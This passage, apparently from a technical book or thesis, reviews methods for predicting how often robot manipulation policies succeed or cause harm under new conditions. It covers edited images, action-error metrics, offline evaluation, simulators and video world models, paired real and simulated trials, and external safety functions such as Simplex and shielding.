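In the real-robot tests by Liao and colleagues, the loss from combined changes was roughly the sum of the losses from each change alone. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* allows a wider check because it tests five policies on 20 combinations of two or three shifts. The table below applies the addition rule to four of the pairs for π0.5, starting from its 93.3% success rate without any shift.

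| Combined shifts | Success with each alone | Expected from adding losses | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different object size; different table texture | 80.8%; 94.2% | 81.7% | 80.8% |
| Tighter opening; different object colour | 70.0%; 92.5% | 69.2% | 12.5% |
| Object dropped during transport; instruction restated | 65.3%; 94.2% | 66.2% | 17.5% |
| Receiving place blocked; robot's joints displaced | 19.8%; 78.3% | 4.8% | 73.8% |

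The rule works for the first pair and fails badly for the other three. The tighter opening and new colour together may have made most of the tasks practically impossible, which would weaken what looks like the clearest case of a dangerous combination. All five policies fell to between 9% and 13%, and such different policies would be unlikely to score so similarly otherwise. Those scores are also close to one in eight, which is what a policy would get if it could do only one of the benchmark's eight tasks. The designers checked the scenes with single shifts in six rounds of human review, but those reviews did not cover the combinations.

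The dropped object is better evidence of a real interaction, because restating an instruction can't make a scene physically harder. The last pair shows the opposite effect, but displacing the robot's joints should not make a blocked receiving place easier to use, so the combined test probably differed from the separate ones in some other way, such as how long the blockage lasted. The benchmark's designers caution that a result below the worst single shift doesn't by itself prove an interaction, since independent failures also accumulate. But if the failures were independent, π0.5 would still succeed about 65% of the time with the tighter opening and new colour, far more than the 12.5% measured.

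An engineer who can't predict the effect of combined shifts by adding their individual effects has to test the combinations directly. The benchmark's 42 shifts form 861 pairs. Testing each pair 20 times on a real robot, at a minute per run, would take 287 hours.

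## Predictions from edited images and recorded data

Even 287 hours of testing would cover only one version of a policy, and engineers retrain policies often. Some methods therefore predict success in a new condition without running the policy there. O'Brien's embedding map does this with images from the new site. In *Predictive Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind present RoboART, which uses a program to edit the new condition into images from the familiar site.

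### From an edited image to a success rate

RoboART uses pictures that the robot's cameras took at the start of ordinary runs and that training did not use. For each new condition, such as blue light or a person at the table, it works as follows:

1. An image generator makes four edited versions of each picture from a written instruction, for example to add a black trash can at the edge of the mat without hiding any object.
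2. A vision-language model, which answers written questions about images, compares the four versions with the original. It picks the best one, or discards the picture if no version shows the change correctly.
3. The policy's own network turns the edited image into an embedding, and a program measures how far this is from the embeddings of familiar training images.
4. The image counts as an anomaly if the distance exceeds a threshold.
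5. The predicted success rate is 1 minus the share of anomalies.

The distance between two embeddings is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between them, so it is 0 when they point the same way. RoboART averages the distances to the k nearest familiar images, with k set to 5 or 10 in the main tests.

The threshold depends on R, the policy's known success rate in ordinary conditions. The program calculates the distances for n ordinary images not used in training and sorts them from smallest to largest. The threshold is the distance at position (n + 1)R, rounded up. This rule comes from a statistical technique called conformal prediction, and ensures that the distance for a new ordinary image has at most a 1 − R chance of exceeding the threshold.

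Suppose a policy succeeds in 65% of ordinary runs and the engineer has 99 ordinary images. The threshold is then the 65th smallest distance, say 0.12. Suppose an edited image's distances from its five nearest familiar images are 0.10, 0.12, 0.14, 0.15 and 0.19. Their average is 0.14, which is above the threshold, so the image is an anomaly. If 80 of 100 images edited to show blue light are anomalies, the predicted success rate in blue light is 20%. If 38 of 100 images with an added person are anomalies, the predicted success rate for that condition is 62%.

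Garg and colleagues set their confidence threshold in much the same way, and RoboART has the same weakness. Its threshold makes the anomaly rate equal the failure rate in ordinary conditions, whether or not unusual images cause the failures. Its predictions rely on the two rates staying equal in new conditions, which only hardware tests can check.

The rule also works poorly for very reliable policies. With 99 images, it gives no threshold for a success rate above 99%. A rate of 99.9% requires at least 999 images, and with exactly 999, the most unusual image sets the threshold.

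### The test on a real arm

Majumdar and colleagues tested RoboART on a robot arm that grasps blocks, plush toys, small cans and artificial fruit. They had trained two policies on more than 3,000 demonstrations, all with the same lighting and a pink mat. Both were diffusion policies, which produce a movement by refining random noise step by step. One produced every movement this way, while the other, a hybrid, could also choose a point and let a conventional motion planner work out the path to it. Each succeeded in about 65% of 30 ordinary trials.

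The researchers then changed one thing at a time. The twelve conditions were three colours of light, three colours of mat, four distracting objects, a person close to the table and a different table height. They ran at least 20 trials per policy in each condition, more than 500 in total. Changing the table height by a few centimetres cut success from about 65% to about 10%, while a person nearby had little effect. RoboART correctly predicted that the table height would reduce success far more than the person would.

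The table shows the average gap between predicted and measured success rates. The rank correlation compares the predicted order of the twelve conditions with their actual order, and a value of 1 means the two orders match.

| | Hybrid policy | Plain diffusion policy |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, edited images | 10 points | 19 points |
| Rank correlation, edited images | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Average error, real images | 20 points | 21 points |
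| Rank correlation, real images | 0.6 | 0.8 |

With 20 trials, a measured success rate differs from the true one by roughly 5 to 9 points on average, so even perfect predictions would have shown an error of that size. The hybrid policy's 10-point error is close to this range. The 19-point error is about twice what chance would produce, though the researchers describe it as roughly within the noise too.

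The good result for the hybrid policy also depended on two settings, k and the number of familiar images. The error ranged from 10 to 23 points as the researchers varied them, and the main result uses the best combination. An engineer with no hardware results from the new conditions could not calculate these errors to choose the settings.

The last two rows show a separate check that used about 20 real images from each condition instead of the edited ones. The predictions did not improve overall. The smaller number of images explains some of the error, but more realistic editing alone may not make the method much more accurate. For the plain diffusion policy, most of the real images counted as anomalies under the usual threshold, so the researchers recalculated the threshold as if the policy succeeded in 80% of ordinary runs instead of 65%.

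An error of 19 points is easier to accept for a rare condition. If 5% of a factory's runs take place under blue light, such an error in that cell changes the predicted ML Dependability by only about one point. RoboART could therefore help fill cells that have no tests.

Predictions can also help engineers decide what to train on next, and for this they only need to rank the conditions correctly. Majumdar and colleagues collected about 100 new demonstrations, or an hour of data, in each of the three conditions where the hybrid policy was predicted to perform worst: blue light, the changed table height and a blue mat. After further training on a mix of old and new data, the policy's success rate was two to seven times as high as before in these conditions, and two to five times as high under other colours of light and mat, for which they had collected no new data. They did not train a comparison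 policy on the same amount of data from randomly chosen conditions, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from choosing the worst ones.

### Changes that an edited image misses

Majumdar and colleagues acknowledge that RoboART cannot predict the effects of changes that don't show in the images, such as a different weight. Nor can it predict the effects of changes in friction or of delayed control timing, which caused most of the policies in *LIBERO-Pro2.0* to fail. Because RoboART edits only the first image of a run, it also misses later changes, such as a container that moves while the robot is carrying an object to it.

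Edited images can depict visible changes inaccurately. The edits for coloured light left the shadows unchanged. The generator edited the overhead and wrist images separately, so an added object could differ in shape or position between them. To imitate a new table height, the researchers changed the colour of the mat and zoomed in on the table.

Distance also seems to predict success better for some visible changes than for others. *Beyond End-Task Success* (2026) tested whether the visual distance between a recorded robot experience and a new scene predicts success in that scene. For policies that use images, a randomly chosen success had a smaller distance than a randomly chosen failure 85% to 96% of the time when the scene's appearance changed, but only 70% to 91% of the time when its layout changed. RoboART's embedding comes from the policy itself, so if the network learned to ignore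 something important, the distance will still be small for an image that shows it.

### Action error at the decisive moments

An engineer can also predict performance without moving the robot, by giving the policy images from recorded demonstrations and comparing its proposed actions with the demonstrator's. The usual measure, mean squared error (MSE), is often a poor predictor of success because most of a recording shows free movement, where many different paths are equally good.

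Suppose a demonstration has 90 steps of carrying a bottle and 10 steps of grasping it. Policy A has an error of 4 while carrying and 1 while grasping, and policy B has an error of 1 while carrying and 9 while grasping. The median error over the whole recording is 4 for A and 1 for B, so B looks better although it probably misses the bottle. A is clearly better when the median is taken over only the grasping steps, where it is 1 for A and 9 for B.

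*Critical Interval MSE* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts only the decisive moments of each demonstration, which an AI agent marks according to a written protocol. An interval starts when the gripper is about 5 centimetres from an object it will touch, or about 10 centimetres from a target that needs careful alignment. The agent also marks risky handling, such as moving a fragile object, and leaves out long free movements. If the demonstrator tried a step several times, only the last attempt counts.

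Two adjustments bring the comparison closer to a real run. A policy usually predicts a series of future actions at once, and robot software often averages the overlapping predictions to smooth the movement, so Huang and colleagues average them too. They also allow small differences in timing. At each decisive moment, the error is

error = min over P of (1/|P|) · Σ ‖predicted action p − demonstrated action q‖²

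where P is a way of pairing predicted steps with demonstrated ones in order, |P| is the number of pairs, and the sum runs over those pairs. In the simulated tests, paired steps could be at most one step apart. The final score, CI-MSE, is the median of these errors over all decisive moments.

Huang and colleagues compared the score with the success rates of 27 policies in simulation. The table gives rank correlations, where −1 is ideal because a lower error should mean more success.

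| Conditions | Ordinary MSE | CI-MSE |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | −0.61 | −0.87 |
| Objects outside the trained area | −0.77 | −0.88 |
| New background and table texture | −0.68 | −0.66 |
| Tasks absent from training | −0.36 | −0.69 |

In the familiar conditions, the policy with the lowest ordinary MSE succeeded in 10.8% of its runs, while the one with the lowest CI-MSE succeeded in 53.3%, the highest rate among the 27 policies. Selecting the decisive moments accounted for most of the improvement and on its own moved the correlation from −0.61 to −0.78. CI-MSE had no advantage in rank correlation when the background and texture changed. On unseen tasks, the policy with the lowest CI-MSE had a success rate 12 points below the best. Many policies almost never succeeded in these two conditions, which made the policies hard to rank.

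CI-MSE ranks policies but does not predict a success rate. Seven of the 27 policies had nearly identical scores (0.00289 to 0.00292), but their success rates ranged from 17.5% to 28.7%. Each rate comes from 240 runs, so chance explains only part of the spread. Judging a new condition also requires demonstrations from it, so someone usually has to operate a robot there by hand.

The results on a real arm were less consistent. Huang and colleagues compared four policies on each of four tasks, once with new objects and once in new environments. CI-MSE ranked all four policies correctly in four of the eight comparisons. A random ranking of four policies has a 1 in 24 chance of being right, so one perfect ranking is weak evidence, but four are unlikely to be luck.

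The predictions were worse for two tasks in which different people recorded the training data and the comparison demonstrations. When the robot unplugged a charger in new environments, CI-MSE gave the lowest error to the worst policy. Under the researchers' rating system, the best policy's expected score against that policy in head-to-head comparisons was about 89%, with ties counting as half. A policy can thus get a poor CI-MSE score for moving differently from the new demonstrator, even if its movements accomplish the task.

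### Failures that never appear in a demonstration

In *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, Cowling (2026) compared ordinary action error with the results of 930 runs in which a low-cost arm had to put a ball in a basket. The type of policy with the lowest error succeeded in only 3 of 110 runs, and in 96% of its runs the arm never left its resting position. Its error was low partly because it was scored on fewer future steps than some other policies. The main problem, however, was that the recordings contained no example of this failure, because the human operator always moved the arm.

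A policy that does nothing even matches part of the recordings perfectly, because the arm stood still for a moment before each demonstration began. When Cowling cut these idle moments out of the training data, success rose from 2 in 40 runs to 34 in 70, although the measured action error became slightly worse. CI-MSE would probably miss this failure too, since its intervals begin just before contact and leave out the start of the run.

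For SmolVLA, a small VLA model, success fell as action error rose in the runs where the arm moved, with a strong rank correlation of −0.81. A few runs on the real robot to check whether the arm starts moving would therefore make the offline score much more useful.

Recorded data is also weak at predicting performance on tasks that involve contact. *From Teleoperation to Long-Horizon Dexterity* (Abbas, Jain and colleagues, 2026) compared 67 offline measures with about 1,700 real trials in which a five-fingered robot hand tried to grasp a network cable and plug it in. Only five measures tracked success at plugging in, and only within one family of policies. All five measured how smooth and direct the predicted movement was. None of the 67 tracked success at grasping, perhaps because grasps fail at first contact, and replaying a recording doesn't show what happens after the policy's own bad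 contact. The study did not test CI-MSE, but CI-MSE relies on the same kind of replay.

### Estimating a rate from recorded runs

Off-policy evaluation, a technique from reinforcement learning, can turn recordings into a predicted success rate. In Deng, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *RoboFQE*, the recordings can come from people or from other policies, and can include failures. A second network, Q, learns to estimate the chance of success if the robot takes a given action now and the policy under evaluation controls it afterwards. At the last step of a recorded run, the correct value is 1 for success and 0 for failure. At every earlier step, training pushes Q towards

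Q(image now, recorded action) = Q(next image, the policy's action there)

Suppose closing the gripper at the next image has a value of 0.9 and moving on has a value of 0.2. If the policy would close the gripper there, the current step gets 0.9, whatever the recorded robot did next. Training repeats this update until the values at the start of the runs reflect the outcomes. The average value at the first images is the predicted success rate.

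Deng and colleagues predicted the success rates of three policies on three block-stacking tasks with a real arm. None of the recordings came from these policies. The average error was 7.5% of the true value, or about 6 percentage points for a policy that succeeds 81% of the time. This is impressive given that the AI model that labelled the recorded runs as successes or failures was right only 83% of the time. But the recordings showed the same tasks on the same arm, so the test did not cover new operating conditions.

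A simulated test came closer to a change of conditions, because the recordings came from three environments and the policy ran in a fourth. RoboFQE predicted that the policy would complete the first task in 95% of runs, and the true rate was 96%. For five tasks in a row, it predicted 54%, but the true rate was 76%. Deng and colleagues attribute the growing gap to a lack of recordings that start where the later tasks begin. Three video world models, which generate the images a run would produce, did worse and predicted 0% for all five tasks. Deng and colleagues have not established whether their method can rank policies on tasks missing from the recordings.

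### Predicting harm

Majumdar, Huang and Deng all compare their predictions with success or progress on the task, and none counts harmful failures separately. RoboFQE could in principle predict Harmful Undependability if the engineer labelled each recorded run by whether it caused harm. But careful demonstrators rarely cause harm, and if none of the recorded runs is harmful, every training value is 0 and the network will learn to predict no harm for any policy.

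Changing the labels would not improve RoboART, because a distance only measures how unfamiliar an image is. An unfamiliar scene may make one policy freeze and another swing its arm into a bystander. Familiar scenes can also be dangerous. O'Brien's simulated arm collided only when its goal was distant, and distant goals were a normal part of its task.

In the trials with a person near the table, the robot grasped objects about as often as before, but the published results do not include how close the arm came to the person. If a policy's embedding hardly changes when someone steps up to the table, RoboART will predict a normal success rate. The arm's movements may hardly change either, even if the person's hand is in the way.

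## Predictions from simulators and video world models

A still, edited image of a person at the table can't show whether the arm will hit that person. Engineers can see the consequences of a policy's actions without a real robot by running the policy in a substitute environment. The environment supplies camera images, the policy outputs a movement, and the environment computes the next images. This repeats until the run ends, and then someone labels the outcome as they would for a real run. RoboART evaluated only the first image of a run, whereas in these simulated runs an early mistake can lead to later ones.

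The substitute for the real environment can be a physics simulator, which calculates movements from 3D models, masses and friction. It can also be a world model, a network that has learned from videos how a scene changes after each action and generates the next images. O'Brien's arm operated only in simulation, so the simulator did not have to match a real environment. For a real arm, going from the simulator or world model to the factory is another distribution shift.

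### Ranking policies and predicting success rates

*Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (Li, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) concluded that simulation can be a reliable proxy for tests on real robots. "Reliable" can mean that the simulator ranks several policies correctly, or that it predicts how often one policy will succeed in a given condition. Most of the published evidence concerns ranking, but a factory that has already chosen its policy needs the success rate.

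Suppose three policies succeed in 90%, 60% and 30% of real runs, and in 45%, 30% and 15% of simulated ones. The simulator ranks them correctly but predicts half the true success rate for each. Pearson's correlation r, the usual measure of agreement, is still 1, its maximum, because it measures how closely the pairs of numbers follow a rising straight line, whatever the line's slope or height.

Another common measure, the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV), uses only the order of the simulator's scores. For each policy, it takes the largest difference in real performance from any policy that the simulator ranks in the wrong order relative to it, and then averages these differences over all policies. In the example above, the MMRV is 0, the best possible value. If the simulator had swapped the 90% and 60% policies, each would have a violation of 0.3 and the remaining policy none, for an MMRV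 of 0.2.

### Correcting a simulator with paired trials

An engineer can measure a simulator's error by running some scenarios both in reality and in simulation. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called SureSim. It applies prediction-powered inference, a statistical technique that corrects many predictions with a few trusted measurements. In astronomy, for example, people classify a few galaxy images by hand, a vision program classifies many more, and the hand-labelled images show how far off the program's average is.

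Let Y be the real result of a scenario and f its simulated result, both between 0 and 1. With n scenarios run both ways and N more run only in simulation, the estimate is

Real success rate ≈ (1/N) Σ f + (1/n) Σ (Y − f)

The first sum is over the extra simulations and the second is over the pairs. If all scenarios come from the same distribution, the estimate is right on average no matter how inaccurate the simulator is, because the second term removes the simulator's average error.

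Suppose a policy succeeds in 80% of 1,000 simulated runs. The engineer also has 50 pairs, in which it succeeds 76% of the time in simulation and 60% in reality. The simulator is therefore 16 points too optimistic, and the estimate is 80% − 16% = 64%. The 50 pairs might look like this:

| | Real success | Real failure |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated success | 28 | 10 |
| Simulated failure | 2 | 10 |

The two results disagree in 12 pairs, or 24%. The variance of the estimate is the variance of the correction plus that of the simulated average:

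(0.24 − 0.16²)/50 + (0.8 × 0.2)/1,000 = 0.00445

The standard error is the square root of the variance, 6.7 percentage points. The 50 real trials alone would give an estimate of 60% with a standard error of 6.9 points, so adding the 1,000 simulations reduces the standard error about as much as four more real trials would. Unlimited simulation would reduce it only to 6.5 points, because the correction would still be estimated from 50 pairs.

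The gain depends on how often the two results disagree, as the next table shows for the same success rates of 76% and 60%.

| Disagreeing pairs | Simulation too optimistic; too pessimistic | Standard error | Real trials needed for the same precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8; 0 | 5.3 points | 84 |
| 12 | 10; 2 | 6.7 points | 54 |
| 16 | 12; 4 | 7.8 points | 40 |

The simulator's bias is 16 points in every row. A constant bias matters little because the engineer can subtract it, but scattered disagreements make that correction uncertain. With 16 scattered disagreements, the engineer would do better to ignore the simulations.

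Some disagreement between simulated and real outcomes comes from chance rather than a bad simulator. If a policy has a 60% chance of success from every starting position, the outcomes will differ in 48% of single paired runs even with a perfect simulator. Badithela and colleagues therefore averaged many simulated runs for each real starting position and used the same random seed in both environments.

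### What the pairs saved

Badithela and colleagues tested SureSim on a real arm with about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. They made a 3D model of each from a single photograph and added more than 2,100 objects from an existing simulation library. They gave partial credit for runs, such as half a point for a successful grasp.

Their first policy had learned only to put a tomato on a plate, and they tested it on other objects. They paired an object's average score over five real runs with its average over 100 simulated ones, and the two averages had a correlation of 0.72. With 60 paired objects and 700 simulated ones, the 90% confidence interval narrowed from 18.7 points to 16. SureSim needed over 25% fewer real trials than real tests alone would have for an interval that narrow.

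The second policy was π0, fine-tuned on seven objects. Across four starting positions, the correlation was 0.59 and the saving was over 20%. When the researchers left out the fourth position, which was difficult both in reality and in simulation, the correlation fell to about −0.05 and the saving disappeared. The simulator could apparently distinguish the difficult position from the easy ones but couldn't predict the smaller differences among the easy ones. A high correlation may therefore come from one obvious contrast in the test set, so an engineer interested in subtler changes can't rely on it.

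### Which conditions the interval covers

SureSim's interval applies to the average score over the distribution from which the engineer drew the scenarios. Its mathematical guarantee holds even if the sample is small or the simulator is inaccurate, but only if the pairs and the extra simulations come from that same distribution. In the experiments, the extra objects came from a different collection. The researchers removed objects with no counterpart among the real ones, but the two distributions can still differ even when the objects have similar categories and shapes.

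The guarantee also applies only to the average across conditions, not to each condition. Suppose all 50 pairs in the worked example came from runs in white light, and the policy also succeeds in 80% of simulated runs in blue light. Subtracting the same 16 points gives 64%, but that estimate is valid only if the simulator's error is the same under both lights. If the real camera works poorly in blue light and the simulated one does not, the true rate could be 10%. To use SureSim with reweighting, the engineer needs pairs in every cell that matters, or at least a random sample of pairs from the new operating conditions.

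Badithela and colleagues see video world models as a possible replacement for the physics simulator, because building simulated scenes takes a lot of work. The same correction would apply, and its value would again depend on how closely the paired results agree.

### Running a policy inside a video model

Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, built such an environment at Google DeepMind from Veo 2, a text-to-video model. They trained it further on robot recordings to generate the images that would follow from a picture of the scene and a sequence of robot poses. The two-armed robot has four cameras, and the model generates all four views as tiles of one picture to keep them consistent. The policy uses the generated views to choose its next movements, and the model continues the video from there.

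A video world model doesn't require anyone to build a 3D model of the scene or estimate its friction, but its only record of where objects are is what it carries over from earlier images. If a cup fades from the generated images, the policy can no longer grasp it. Each generated image also helps determine the next, so small errors accumulate. In *GigaWorld-1*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) followed several video models for 40 seconds and found that some began with plausible scenes but later changed the viewpoint or turned objects into something else.

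Good-looking video is a poor guide to whether a world model can test policies. Ma and colleagues had people judge whether generated runs ended like the real ones, and compared these judgements with automatic measures of video quality. Background stability correlated negatively with the human scores (−0.45). A model can keep the background perfectly stable by generating a still picture, in which the robot does not respond to commands.

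### Strong agreement across policies

In *RoboWorld*, published in July, Jeon, Ye and colleagues (2026) limit the accumulation of errors by training the world model partly on its own imperfect images. They tested it on eight policies from RoboArena, a ranking based on real-robot tests. Each simulated run started from the first images of a real test and lasted 30 seconds, and GPT-4o scored the video from 0 to 5. The 4,186 runs took 100 hours on one H100 processor, and the average scores correlated almost perfectly with the real leaderboard (r = 0.989).

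The scoring explains part of this success. If an object vanishes after the robot has begun to handle it, the policy can still get 4 points, because the fault lies with the world model. That is fair when comparing policies, but an average of such scores doesn't measure how often a policy will finish its task. When Jeon and colleagues counted only full successes, the correlation was still high, at 0.901, but a correlation measures agreement across policies, not the error in any one policy's predicted success rate.

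They also edited the starting images to show eight extreme places, including a spacecraft and a disaster site, and the correlation with the leaderboard remained at 0.970. But the leaderboard came from runs in ordinary rooms, not the extreme places, so the correlation shows only that the edits hardly changed the predicted order. A world model whose predictions didn't depend on the surroundings would produce the same result.

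*Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) provides the best evidence for accurate rates. Robot recordings mostly show successes, so a world model trained on them has few examples of what happens when a gripper opens too early. Tu and colleagues altered the actions in successful recordings, had their model generate videos of the consequences, and rewarded it when the videos followed the altered actions and looked physically possible. Before this training, a cup in the generated videos could stay in mid-air after the gripper released it, but afterwards it fell.

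They evaluated six policies on the same 90 real test sessions. The predicted and real success rates had a correlation of 0.983 and differed by 2.4 percentage points on average. Two independent sets of 90 real runs would usually differ by more, about 5 or 6 points at success rates between 20% and 80%.

This is because the model had the advantage of receiving each policy's sequence of actions along with the first image. It had to predict what those actions would do, but not which actions the policy would choose after seeing the results. Under a new condition, predicting those choices is often the important part. If blue light makes a policy reach for the wrong object, an engineer has no recording of that movement until the policy has run in blue light or in a substitute that reproduces its effect.

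### New conditions and unsafe behaviour

Choromanski and colleagues tested how policies react to new conditions. They first compared eight versions of a Gemini Robotics policy in 80 combinations of scene and instruction, covering five tasks. The world model ranked the versions accurately but underestimated their success rates.

To create the new conditions, the researchers used an image editor to change the overhead picture and a second version of Veo to generate matching views for the other cameras. The edits added a coloured cloth, a small or large soft toy, or an unfamiliar object that the robot had to handle. They then built the same scenes in the laboratory and ran the policies there. The whole project included more than 1,600 real trials.

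For the best policy, the world model correctly predicted that the toys would reduce the success rate the least, the cloth more, and the unfamiliar object the most. The correlation between predicted and real success was 0.86, which is weak evidence by itself because there were only four kinds of change. The predicted rates were again too low. The world model also compared five policies well under new backgrounds and toys, but less well with unfamiliar objects, where all five had low success rates.

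The videos also showed why the policy failed. When told to put a pink brush in a bowl, it went for a familiar banana instead. A success rate wouldn't show this mistake. An engineer who saw it could respond by training the policy on more kinds of objects.

Choromanski and colleagues then used the same method to look for unsafe behaviour. A language model helped select scenes with a hazard and an ambiguous request, where the robot's movements would determine whether it harmed anyone or anything. In one generated video, a policy told to quickly grab a red block touched a person's hand. In another, it closed a laptop that still had scissors on it. The researchers recreated both scenes with real props and saw the same behaviour.

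This is an advantage over the methods that only rank success, since it found two specific dangers without putting anyone at risk. But the published results are examples. They don't include a harm rate or real tests of scenes in which the world model predicted no harm, so the number of dangers it missed is unknown.

### Where generated failures differ

In *WorldFailBench*, also from October 2026, Zhang, Tang and colleagues examined failures in more detail. They tested seven world models, mostly against conventional physics simulators, where they could repeat a scene exactly and change one thing at a time. Their main results compare the models with RoboTwin, a simulator of two-armed tasks, after further training each model on RoboTwin recordings. These results therefore show how well a world model can imitate another environment, but they don't directly show how well it predicts a real robot.

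They first sorted failures into planning failures, such as reaching for the wrong object, and execution failures, such as dropping the right one. The seven models' predictions of how often each type occurred were off by 15.9 to 33.5 percentage points on average. When the researchers repeated the runs in RoboTwin, the difference was 6.1 points, so chance explains only a small part of the error.

Such errors can leave the predicted success rate unchanged. Suppose a policy has planning failures in 10% of its runs and execution failures in 30%. A world model that predicts 26% and 14% is wrong by 16 points on each, but its predicted success rate of 60% is correct. The same could happen with task failures and harmful failures.

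The models also predict failures at the wrong stage of a task. In a task where the robot sorted blocks by size, one policy failed while grasping the small block in 66% of its RoboTwin runs and while placing a block in 16%. The world model DreamDojo predicted 6% for grasping and 46% for placing. The difference is serious for an engineer worried about dropped objects, because a failed grasp leaves the block on the table.

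The last test is the most relevant to operating conditions. Zhang and colleagues searched for pairs of conditions that differed only slightly in an object's position, orientation or size, but whose success rates differed by at least 30 points. They chose 60 pairs, remeasured the success rates with new runs, and used each world model to predict the difference in success rate within each pair.

| What changed | Direction predicted correctly | Average error in the size of the change |
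|---|---|---|
| Position | 49% to 69% | 46 to 59 points |
| Orientation | 26% to 59% | 49 to 72 points |
| Size | 29% to 76% | 50 to 65 points |

The ranges cover the seven models. A prediction of no change counts as a wrong direction. Repeating the runs in RoboTwin gave the correct direction in at least 95% of cases, with an average error of 2 points or less.

In one case, a policy's success rate in RoboTwin fell from 100% to 0% when the researchers turned a bottle by another 20 degrees. Two of the seven world models predicted a drop of only 20 percentage points, one predicted no change, and four predicted that success would rise.

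The models understated the size of the change in 400 of 420 predictions. This count is limited evidence that they missed these boundaries, because the predictions are not independent (every model was tested on the same 60 pairs) and the researchers had picked pairs with large changes. When success falls from 100% to 0%, for example, a model can't overstate the change. The average errors of around 50 points and the predictions in the wrong direction are better evidence.

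### How both sets of results can hold

A world model can be right on average and wrong about every condition. In the earlier two-cell example, the robot did harm only when its goal was far away. Suppose a world model blurs the difference between near and far goals and predicts the overall test rate of 4% for both:

| | Near goals | Far goals | Tests (20% far) | Factory (70% far) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
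| True harm rate | 0% | 20% | 4% | 14% |
| World model | 4% | 4% | 4% | 4% |

The model's prediction for the tests is exact. If it blurs other policies in the same way, it will also rank them perfectly, with r = 1. But it will predict 4% harm in the factory instead of 14%, because reweighting needs the separate rates, which the model does not preserve.

Averaging across tasks helps in the same way. RoboWorld had over 500 runs per policy, from many rooms and tasks, so a model that underestimates success with cups and overestimates it with cloths can still get the total about right. Jeon and colleagues found that the correlation rose as they added runs. Zhang and colleagues instead compared five policies within each task and then averaged the correlations. For success rates, the averages ranged from −0.31 to 0.60 across the seven world models. Repeated RoboTwin runs reached 0.94, so the policies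 differed enough to rank, but the world models ranked them badly.

The studies also used different models and different tests. *WorldFailBench* did not include RoboWorld, the Veo system or the model by Tu and colleagues, and some of these might have done better. Its policies and world models used a single camera view, whereas RoboWorld generates three and the Veo system four. Because Zhang and colleagues deliberately chose steep changes, the errors they report don't show how wrong a model would be for an ordinary change of scene. The high correlations don't show this either, because they hardly test individual conditions.

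### Predicting harm

Harm is likely to depend on the kind of steep changes that *WorldFailBench* examined. For example, O'Brien's simulated arm collided only when its goal was beyond a certain distance. A world model that smooths out this boundary will predict too much harm for goals just inside it and too little for goals just beyond it.

An engineer also can't assume that the errors are on the safe side. Tu and colleagues found that earlier world models reproduced failed runs less faithfully than successful ones and tended to make them look like successes. But the Veo system predicted too few successes. In a LIBERO task tested by Zhang and colleagues, DreamDojo predicted that three policies would fail to grasp a soup can in 98% to 100% of runs, when the true failure rates were 18% to 36%. Even a model that exaggerates failure may understate harm, because if it wrongly predicts that the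 robot won't pick up the can, it can't predict injuries from the robot dropping it.

Physical contact is particularly hard for video models to predict. In one video generated by Veo, a new object appeared while the gripper was touching another, and Choromanski and colleagues name contact with small objects as a remaining weakness. Video also doesn't measure forces, so it can't show whether a squeeze stays within the contact limits. A physics simulator does calculate forces, but their accuracy depends on how well the engineer has modelled the robot and the body part.

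Automatic scoring adds another source of error. Ma and colleagues had a vision-language model rate the realism of contact, friction and inertia in generated videos. Its ratings correlated slightly negatively (−0.11) with human scores of how well the runs matched reality. They later trained a similar model on human scores, and it gave the same score as people for 88% of videos. However, those scores covered the task's outcome and the quality of the video, not injuries.

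Paired trials can correct all these errors on average, but they don't reduce the number of real runs needed to show that harm is rare. The true harm rate is at most the simulated rate plus the share of runs that are harmful in reality but not in simulation. If 50 pairs contain no real harm, the rule of three limits that share to 6%, and even a million harmless simulations don't lower this limit. The 50 real runs alone give the same 6% bound on harm. Showing that at most one run in 1,000 is harmful would take about 3,000 harmless real runs, with or without paired simulations.

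A simulator or world model is more useful for finding dangers to test. After a generated video shows the gripper touching a hand, an engineer can rebuild the scene with a dummy hand, measure the contact force and define a cell for hands near the target object. To learn how often the model misses a danger, the engineer has to rebuild a random sample of the scenes it predicted to be harmless. If all 60 scenes in a sample are harmless in reality, then with 95% confidence at most 5% of the scenes the model predicts to be harmless are harmful.

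## Safety functions and the harm they can bound

Tests and simulations cannot easily show that a policy rarely causes harm. Instead, functional safety engineers usually accept that a process may go wrong and add a safety function outside it to limit the harm.

### From relief valves to networks

O'Brien introduces the idea with an example from chemical plants. If the pressure in a vessel gets too high, a relief valve releases some of the material into another chamber until the pressure is safe. Like the door interlocks on a microwave oven, the valve works the same way whatever caused the problem. Engineers can test it on a bench without running the reaction. If a similar device could protect people from a robot, the device's designers would not need to understand the network that controls the robot.

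Control engineers had long used the idea behind the thesis's safety functions, and others had already applied it to learned controllers, although the thesis presents its functions as the first for neural networks in safety-critical tasks. In the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, a complex controller runs the machine until the machine nears the edge of the region where a simple, verified controller can still recover it. The simple controller then takes over. A reference governor leaves the main controller in charge but changes its target if pursuing the original one would break a limit. In shielding, which Alshiekh and colleagues presented in 2018, a program built from a formal safety rule corrects the unsafe actions of a reinforcement-learning agent.

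In a footnote to the 2019 paper, O'Brien and colleagues compare their safety function to a governor. Their main addition was to set the function's limit from the harmful failures found in testing, and to measure separately how it affects harm and task completion.

The technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, which the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) reproduces word for word, describes three arrangements of this kind. In the first, a monitor switches to a conventional backup controller or turns the power off when it detects a problem. In the second, a supervisor keeps the network's outputs within safe limits. These two resemble Simplex and shielding. In the third, several networks do the same job and vote, which protects people only if the networks make different mistakes.

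### A cap on the goal

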